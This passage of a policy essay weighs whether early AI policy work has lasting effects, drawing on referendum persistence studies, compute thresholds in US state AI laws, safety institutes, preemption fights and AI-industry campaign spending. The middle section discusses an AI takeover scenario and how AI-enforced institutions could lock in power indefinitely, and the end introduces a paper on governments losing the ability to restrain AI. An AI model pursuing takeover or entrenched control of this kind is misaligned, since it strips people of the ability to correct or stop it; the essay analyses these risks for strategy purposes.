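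Economists have also disputed how often early accidents do lasting harm. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, distinguish three situations: an early choice may last without being worse than the alternatives, it may turn out to be worse in a way nobody could have foreseen, or it may be an inferior choice that people could have avoided. Only the third would show that markets make correctable errors, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it depends on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". If a neglected technology will be better in the long run, somebody can patent it, invest in it and wait for the profits. Their example is the contest between video-recorder formats. A later survey by Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets had locked in inferior outcomes, but noted that less was known about what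 happens outside markets.

Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better political institution, and that politicians facing an election in two years are unlikely to act like patient investors. This seems right, so harmful lock-in is probably more common in politics than in the market for video recorders. But he accepts that policymakers, unlike historians, should care about whether anyone could have recognised the error beforehand, and so should people deciding when to do AI strategy work. If an AI law turns out to be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, the fact that it lasted doesn't show that more work at the start would have helped, because that work could just as easily have gone into supporting the law.

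### A century of close referendums

The most direct evidence on how long policy choices last comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford. He collected the histories of more than 800 state policies that had been put to close US referendums since 1900, and checked whether each was in force decades later. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he describes the study as the first systematic evidence on the question.

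Freitas-Groff compared only referendums decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50%. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to win its referendum and to come in later if it loses. A policy that gets 50.3% probably has much the same supporters and opponents as one that gets 49.7%, and bad weather on polling day could decide which of them passes. If the narrow winners are in force much more often many years later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity design*, because it measures any jump in later outcomes at the threshold.

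*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023) reports that just under 80% of proposals that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. About half of the persistence among the winners was therefore path dependence. Out of 100 proposals that narrowly passed, nearly 40 would probably have been in force even if they had failed, and about 40 more were in force because of the vote.

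Much of the catching up happened in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap closed very slowly. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found a similar early recovery in local votes on land conservation. Places that had narrowly rejected a proposal later held about 0.5 more referendums than places that had narrowly approved one, and passed about 0.28 more. By that count, supporters of conservation made up a little over a quarter of their loss.

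Freitas-Groff's result was much the same across policy topics, political leanings and expected effects on the state's budget. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the gap larger. Smaller samples of American legislation and foreign referendums gave similar results. The effect may be somewhat weaker for policies with broader support, since they are more likely to pass eventually anyway. In his simulation, the effect after a century was about 25% smaller for proposals with more than 55% of the vote.

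Freitas-Groff estimated that a narrow win adds, on average, at least 100 years to the time a policy is in force. Effective altruist organisations had typically assumed about five years when estimating the value of a policy campaign. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected that the five-year figure might roughly account for other factors, such as benefits that shrink while the law remains in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that the yearly benefit and the number of years depend on each other. He could accept 50 to 100 years, but still thought that five or ten was too low by a factor of about ten.

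Campaigning for a proposal that nobody else would pursue has a larger effect than tipping a vote that is already going to happen. One estimate, which relies on an assumption its author calls fairly strong, puts the effect of a successful campaign at around 60 percentage points, compared with about 40 for the vote alone. This is roughly what Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model would predict.

Freitas-Groff found that the lasting results of close votes were best explained by people ceasing to pay attention. Referendums tend to happen when interest in an issue is unusually high. Interest then drifts back to its normal level, and few people bother to reopen the question. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies built up their own support.

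This differs from Pierson's explanation in a way that matters for premise 2. On Pierson's account, anyone who wants to change an old policy has to overcome the people and organisations that have adapted to it. If the policy has lasted mainly because nobody was looking, a determined newcomer might change it quite easily. An hour spent on a forgotten AI rule in 2035 could then achieve a lot, even though the rule had lasted for years. Freitas-Groff measured how often policies change, not how much effort it takes to change them. His study is therefore strong evidence that early choices last, but much weaker evidence that they will be hard to change later.

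### How far this applies to AI policy

AI policy attracts more attention than the typical subject of a state referendum. Freitas-Groff found that policies were somewhat less persistent if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage before the election cycle. If policies last because people lose interest in them, policies on a subject that draws growing interest should be among the least likely to last. A law that licenses the largest AI developers would probably be debated repeatedly. A dull provision, such as one specifying which office receives accident reports, could survive for decades because nobody campaigns about it. Early work on dull provisions may therefore last longer than early work on famous ones, though it won't necessarily do more good.

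Most AI laws are also easy to bargain over. Legislators can raise or lower a fine, a reporting deadline or the computing power threshold at which the law applies. Freitas-Groff found hints that this flexibility makes policies less persistent. In his cases from the US Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. If supporters of an AI bill lose narrowly, they may get half of it passed two years later. The result of a close vote would then matter less than the referendum figures suggest.

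Freitas-Groff himself remarked that policies last so long that changes in technology may do more than politics to end their usefulness, and he mentioned transformative AI as something that could upend everything. If an AI law would be useful for only ten years, a narrow win would add between four and ten useful years, because the gap between winners and losers starts at 100 percentage points and is still above 40 after twenty years. That is far less than 100 years, and not far from the five that he criticised.

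Persistence alone doesn't make an early vote worth more than a later one either. A law that narrowly passes in 2032 should last about as long as one that narrowly passes in 2027. The earlier vote is worth more if the five years in between are especially important, or if there won't be another vote because everyone regards the matter as closed. Another commenter on the study pointed out that bad policies last too, which was Flynn's reason for holding back in 2017.

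The referendum study supports a modest version of path dependence for AI policy. An early choice has a good chance of still being in force five or ten years later, which may be all the time that matters if the transition to advanced AI is short. The study gives much less reason to think that the main questions about AI are being settled permanently.

### Could AI make some effects permanent?

People who care about the very long-term future sometimes object that the effects of almost everything we do will "wash out", like the effect of an extra ball in the urn where each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. They usually make an exception for human extinction because it is irreversible. On this view, it makes sense to reduce the risk of extinction but not to try to improve the distant future in other ways, since nobody can predict whether today's efforts will affect it.

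The philosopher William MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that, to answer the objection, an effect must be path-dependent, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we expect the future to be. He thinks several events within our lifetimes could have such effects.

He first argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he sees about an even chance that aliens would someday settle our part of the cosmos. So preventing extinction mainly affects *who* lives here. Similarly, if AI systems took over, they would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future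 must already believe that we can judge some civilisations to be better than others, so they can't dismiss other efforts to improve the future merely because such judgements are hard.

MacAskill also argues that past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of events because they died, their successors wanted something else, or rebels, foreign enemies and new inventions got in their way. Advanced AI could remove many of these obstacles to lasting control.

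MacAskill's main example is a government that dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then makes every military and police system obey the constitution and consult this AI when the meaning is unclear. It keeps copies of the AI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

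Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine the technical side of such a scheme. Computers can already correct random errors in stored data, and the chance that damage will corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. The institution could guard against drifting values by putting each important decision to a majority vote of many AI systems with slightly different experiences. The researchers conclude that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate, because it would meet few new situations that could change its values.

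These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. They assume that people will have learned how to give an AI system a chosen goal reliably, which nobody can do today. The history of dictatorship also supports the argument less than one might expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only four years longer without ageing, so death seems to be a fairly small part of why regimes end. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this could be the most important century in history. He called his discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied a much fuller argument, but whether anyone would build such institutions remains an open question.

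MacAskill thinks that somebody probably would try, because people in power have so often tried to stay there. They wouldn't need the whole technology at the outset. Leaders who can secure their position for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Everything depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose that it is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and keeps halving. The leaders then have about an 81% chance of *never* losing power. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, they have a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and the chance goes on falling towards zero. (The percentages are invented; MacAskill gives only the lengths of the periods.)

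He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement rather than the result of a model. It depends partly on AGI arriving in time, which the forecasting site Metaculus put at 77% by 2045 when he wrote, and partly on his guess that one country or alliance would then become far more powerful than the rest.

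If he is right, an AI law passed in 2027 only has to last until governments can build AI-enforced institutions, and then influence what they build, to have very long-lasting effects. Freitas-Groff's figures make it believable that a law could last that long if the wait is ten or twenty years. It is harder to establish that the law would influence the new institutions. A government that sets up a new order with AI might carry over the existing rules, or it might ignore them and start afresh, in which case the best time to influence it would be shortly before it started. MacAskill suggests that the American Founding Fathers could turn out to have shaped the very distant future, but only if the US wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow are based on liberal ideas. Early AI policy would have the best chance of a similar effect if it changes who will be in charge when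 those institutions are built, or what those people will be allowed to do. For example, limits on how much military AI a single leader can command are more promising than rules about the format of a company's safety report.

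## Which early AI policies have lasted

If AI institutions are settling, officials' choices from 2023 should still shape the laws of 2026, and those choices should have become harder to change. The three years since October 2023 allow a first check. They include a change of US president, a vetoed bill, new state laws on the largest AI models, and repeated federal attempts to override those laws.

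### One number in six texts

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical conditions for which models counted and update them regularly. Until then, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The Commerce Department still hadn't replaced this temporary threshold when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

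By then, Californian legislators had used the number. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, in February 2024, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that its threshold mirrored the one in Biden's order. The final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024), also repeats the order's figures for what counts as a computing cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also uses 10^26.

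| Text | Models covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Over 10^26, with training costs above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Over 10^26, including later training such as fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
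| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in 2025 | Over 10^26, with computing costs above $100 million | Amended before it took effect |
| RAISE Act, final version, 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois, July 2026 | Over 10^26 | Most duties start January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House, July 2026 | Almost the same words as SB 53 | In committee, under revision |

The most revealing change was in New York, where the legislature had passed its own test, which also considered how much a company spent on computing. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act instead adopted California's definition of a frontier model and its rule that the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*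 reports that language from the similar California law replaced much of New York's text.

### Was the number copied or simply sensible?

It makes sense to define the largest models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can estimate that figure before training starts and know in advance whether a law will apply. The threshold of 10^26 operations has also held up so far. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed it today. Drafters might therefore have chosen the same threshold without knowing about Biden's order.

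But other drafters chose a different computing threshold or none. The European Union's AI Act, whose main terms negotiators agreed within weeks of Biden's order, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* has a threshold based only on spending. The executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026 gives no number and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

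A computing threshold was probably a sensible choice that several governments would have made without the 2023 order, but the order strongly influenced the exact figure. If Biden's staff had written 10^25, California and New York might well be using that today. The threshold's spread from state to state looks like the coordination effect that Pierson describes. Reason argues openly for such coordination because a common definition would spare developers from following different rules in each state.

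It is less clear how much the figure matters. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so a threshold of 10^25 would mostly have added older and smaller models from the same companies, along with a few other developers. The figure could matter more over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the number of covered models would nearly double every year even if the law didn't change.

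Changing the figure has become harder with each text. The Secretary of Commerce could have raised or lowered it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency choose a new figure from 2027, but 10^26 would have stayed in place until it did. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. The final version, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature a yearly recommendation that takes account of similar thresholds elsewhere. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a federal official raise the threshold but not lower it. Raising it would keep the rules from covering hundreds of ordinary models, but better algorithms let developers build a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could one day fall below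 the threshold.

This is fairly good evidence for premise 2. In 2023 one official could change the number by editing a draft, but somebody who prefers 10^25 in 2027 will have to persuade three state legislatures, and perhaps Congress. There are still some openings. The California Department of Technology's first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. However, the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page said that it would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, so anyone who starts now will have to wait for the next round.

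### Duties have changed more than definitions

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow the plans they publish. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days and gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns.

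The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". According to its analysis, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by dropping the outside audits that an earlier draft had scheduled for 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

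On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois revived the audits by signing SB 315, which requires developers to pay an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as going a significant step beyond those of California and New York because of this requirement. The audits start in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Advocates of audits thus won in 2026 after losing in 2024 and 2025, but the audits will start two years later than SB 1047 had planned and will check lighter duties on developers. Freitas-Groff saw a similar pattern in the US Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

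It also counts against the broadest reading of premise 2. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, yet Illinois could add its most demanding duty in the third version. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents when it adopted the rest of California's text. Someone who began working on these laws only in 2026 could have had a large effect on what developers must do, but probably not on which developers the laws cover.

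The people behind the laws have stayed involved too. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, and Secure AI Project joined them in sponsoring SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert working group whose report became the basis for SB 53, and Anthropic supported the new bill. Wiener and these groups are an example of early standing bringing later influence, as klevanoff expected. SB 1047 gave them a draft, allies and a list of objections to answer. They would probably have done less well if they had started in 2025.

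### Laws that reach many businesses

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It regulated AI by how people use it rather than by model size, so it affected many ordinary businesses. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the law with a lighter one based on giving notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

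The European Union has kept its AI Act but postponed part of it. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, as planned. The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving most of them to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

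In both places, rules that affect many firms were easier to weaken or delay than rules for a few giant developers. This fits Freitas-Groff's finding about policies that directly affect more people. Two cases are too few to establish the pattern for AI, and Europe delayed its rules partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the international summit at Bletchley Park. Both still exist under other names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main point of contact between AI companies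 and the government.

The American institute has outlasted the administration that created it, and some legislators now want to make it permanent. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would establish CAISI by statute, with a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the US and its competitors.

The people who helped to found these institutes in 2023 seem to have helped to build lasting capacity. They seem to have gained much less lasting control over how governments use it. Governments kept the offices, the practice of testing advanced models, and at least some of the people who know how to do it, but new ministers could change the institutes' purpose with an announcement.

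### Orders and pledges

Biden's reporting requirement was in force for less than 15 months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's order of June 2026 brought back some of the same tasks but made them voluntary. The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

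The earlier order probably did little to cause this return. Defense One (2026) links the administration's change of approach to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials might have wanted early access to such models even if Biden had never asked for reports.

Companies' voluntary promises have been weak in a different way. California's legislature says in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already been publishing safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the law an attempt to turn years of such commitments into something the public can enforce. The promises bound companies only weakly, but they gave legislators a model of what to require. An analyst who helped a company write its first framework may have had more influence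 through SB 53 than through the company.

### Attempts to override the states

All three state laws on the largest models could still lose much of their force through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

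The administration then tried other means, none of them a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules may implicitly override laws like Colorado's.

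Proposals in Congress to override state AI laws became narrower. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill's final wording is not settled.

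A federal law that overrode state laws could still preserve much of their content. The June draft used SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, and both federal texts define a catastrophe much as SB 53 does, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Congress might end California's authority over the largest developers but apply California's definitions nationwide. Work done on those definitions in 2025 would then still have an effect, though work on setting up California's reporting office might not.

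### What three years can establish

Definitions, organisations and copied drafts have lasted better than executive orders and voluntary pledges, partly because more people have to agree to change them. A president can revoke an order alone, and a company can revise its own promise, but repealing a state law takes a majority in each chamber and usually the governor's consent. Copying is also easy, since a legislator's staff can reuse a definition in an afternoon and companies that already comply with it have less reason to object.

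The sample is small, though, and its cases are not independent. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so their laws add less evidence than two separate decisions would. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. Executive orders seem fragile largely because of one change of president. There is also no control group like Freitas-Groff's narrow losers, because nobody can observe what California would have passed in 2025 if Wiener had never introduced SB 1047. Losing proposals have also had only three years to catch up.

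It is also easy to pick only the examples that lasted. Biden's order set three computing thresholds: 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. SB 1047 reused the first and third, and SB 53 kept only the first.

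## How powerful actors become hard to move

Several AI rules made since 2023 have lasted partly because so many people would have to agree to change them. Companies and governments can also become hard to change. Premise 3 of the case for working now is that this is happening in AI, so outsiders should act before it goes much further.

### What counts as entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) starts by loosely defining *entrenchment* as political change becoming harder than it otherwise would, or should, be. Popular support alone doesn't make a law entrenched. Laws against murder, for example, have lasted for centuries, but nobody calls them entrenched, because nearly everyone still wants them.

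Social Security, the American public pension system, is a less obvious case. If most Americans would vote for it again today, it is merely popular. It is entrenched if most would prefer something else but a well-organised group that the programme created stops them from getting it. Franklin Roosevelt hoped that both popularity and entrenchment would protect the programme, and he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

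Calling something harder to change requires a baseline, and Levinson and Sachs describe two. The first is how hard the change would be under a process that followed the majority's wishes more closely. The second is how hard it was to set up the present arrangement. An unpopular senator whom nobody can dislodge is entrenched by the first standard, but not by the second if she had to beat an equally well-protected incumbent to win her seat. The second standard is more useful for deciding when to do AI strategy work, because it compares how hard change is at two different times.

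Political actors can entrench themselves without changing the constitution or election law. In 2011 Republican legislators in Wisconsin cut back the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which pay for and organise much of the Democrats' campaigning. They exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs call this *functional* entrenchment and think it is at least as common as the formal kind.

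Being large is different from being entrenched. Suppose a company's chatbot has a billion users, all of whom could move to a rival in an afternoon and hardly notice. A government could restrict the company without hurting many people, and its users would have little reason to defend it. By contrast, suppose ten people work in an office that checks AI safety reports, and the law lets only a two-thirds majority abolish it. If most legislators want to close the office but they are short of two-thirds, it is entrenched even though it has hardly any power. Real AI companies are somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, which shows that it is large but not how many of them would struggle to leave.

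Entrenchment also differs from lock-in. An entrenched company can still lose its position when a better technology arrives. Releasing a dangerous AI model for anyone to download could have permanent effects even if nobody defends the decision.

### Campaign money

Campaign money entrenches an industry if it makes legislators afraid to pass regulation that their voters want. The cryptocurrency industry developed the method that AI companies now use. In 2024 its main super PAC took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) This year the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that he won.

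AI developers and a few of their leading executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

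Much of this went into one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and groups on the other side spent considerably more to support him. Counts of the total range from $21.3 million (Sledge, 2026, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who told both companies on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

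It's hard to say who won that contest. Leading the Future got rid of an opponent, and other legislators may have noticed. But voters replaced him with someone who also wants to regulate AI.

After the primaries, the AI committees became more cautious. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $31.5 million in reserve at the end of June. The group finished the election with just over $20 million unspent. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

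High success rates can mislead, because committees can reach them by funding candidates who would have won anyway. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won their primaries. White shows that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, though most of that money was crypto's.

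These losses aren't a clean test of AI money either. Democrats did well across the country, so many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their ads. Money spent on safe winners may also still buy a friendly hearing later. But White argues that much of the crypto committees' hold over Congress came from lawmakers' fear that the committees always win, and that the committees have now lost much of that hold. The same probably applies to the AI committees, which never had such a reputation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

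### Lobbying and control of information

Lobbying is cheaper than elections, and spending on it has grown more steadily. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. More than half of this came in the second quarter, when the two companies spent a record $3.17 million and Anthropic alone outspent the chip designer Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta, an older company, still spends more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts its spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months.

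Spending figures don't measure what the lobbyists achieve. The best evidence on that comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of *regulatory capture*, in which industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed these experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

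| Channel of influence | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The high status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. When they imagined capture, they mostly expected weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory, large firms seek strict rules that keep out competitors. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition.

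The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much the channel changes policy. They also predate the super PACs, so donations would presumably rank higher today. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found a similar emphasis on shaping the discussion. It looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles around four events, including the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases. But journalists can't report influence they don't see, and the cases include attempts that may have failed.

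Control of information can probably entrench companies more than any other channel, because it gets stronger as the technology gets more complicated. To judge whether a model is dangerous, a regulator needs to know how the company trained and tested it. If only the company knows, it can choose what to show. Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies publicised their most responsible uses of AI to suggest that new rules were unnecessary. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, compared debating AI companies on technical details to debating the military about its own statistics.

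Officials can seek advice from outside the companies, but many academics need the companies' computers or funding for their research. Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices that couldn't otherwise afford them. These staff help officials avoid badly drafted rules, but the same former congressional aide thought they also sometimes made the strictest rules less likely.

New laws work in the opposite direction. California's requirement to report serious incidents gives officials information that companies might have kept to themselves, and the Illinois audits will do the same. This is a reason to work on disclosure early, since regulators who have seen several years of reports should be harder to mislead.

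### Suppliers, data centres and shareholders

Governments can also become dependent on the companies they regulate. If a ministry used one company's AI to process benefit claims, and no other supplier had the necessary security clearance, an order suspending that company's models would stop the payments. The ministry's officials would therefore have reason to oppose the order, whatever they thought of AI safety. A milder dependence already exists because early access to new models is voluntary under President Trump's June order, so officials who want that access may hesitate to upset the developers.

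Officials can also use AI policy to protect themselves from the public. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can entrench a policy by moving the decision to people who are less responsive to the policy's opponents. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. There may be good reasons for that, but a citizens' group will find an intelligence agency harder to lobby than a congressional committee.

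Data centres create a different kind of resistance. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build and will then bring in $12 billion after running costs. A ban before construction starts costs the investors their expected profit of $2 billion. The same ban on the day the centre opens costs them $12 billion, so they have six times as much reason to fight it, even if public opinion of data centres hasn't changed. The figures are invented, and the sixfold difference holds only if nobody has another use for the building or the chips. Investors lose much less if the government bans only the training of more powerful models, because they can go on selling the use of existing ones.

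Widespread shareholding could lead many more people to oppose rules that hurt AI companies. As pension and index funds buy these companies' shares, such rules will also hurt ordinary people's savings. In November, Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December, the shares stood about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That price implies a company value of around $2.2 trillion.

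On Levinson and Sachs's definition, this would be entrenchment if a minority with large holdings blocked rules that most people want, but not if the legislature was following the wishes of a majority who owned AI shares and preferred higher share prices to stricter rules. Advocates of the rules would have a harder time in either case. But Anthropic's shares have been on the market for less than three weeks, and this mechanism is still a prediction.

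### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Companies' political strength is one part of a broader argument by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all agreed they should.

He starts with a plan for restraint, to look for ways it might fail. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into data centres they monitor, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models that weren't dangerous.

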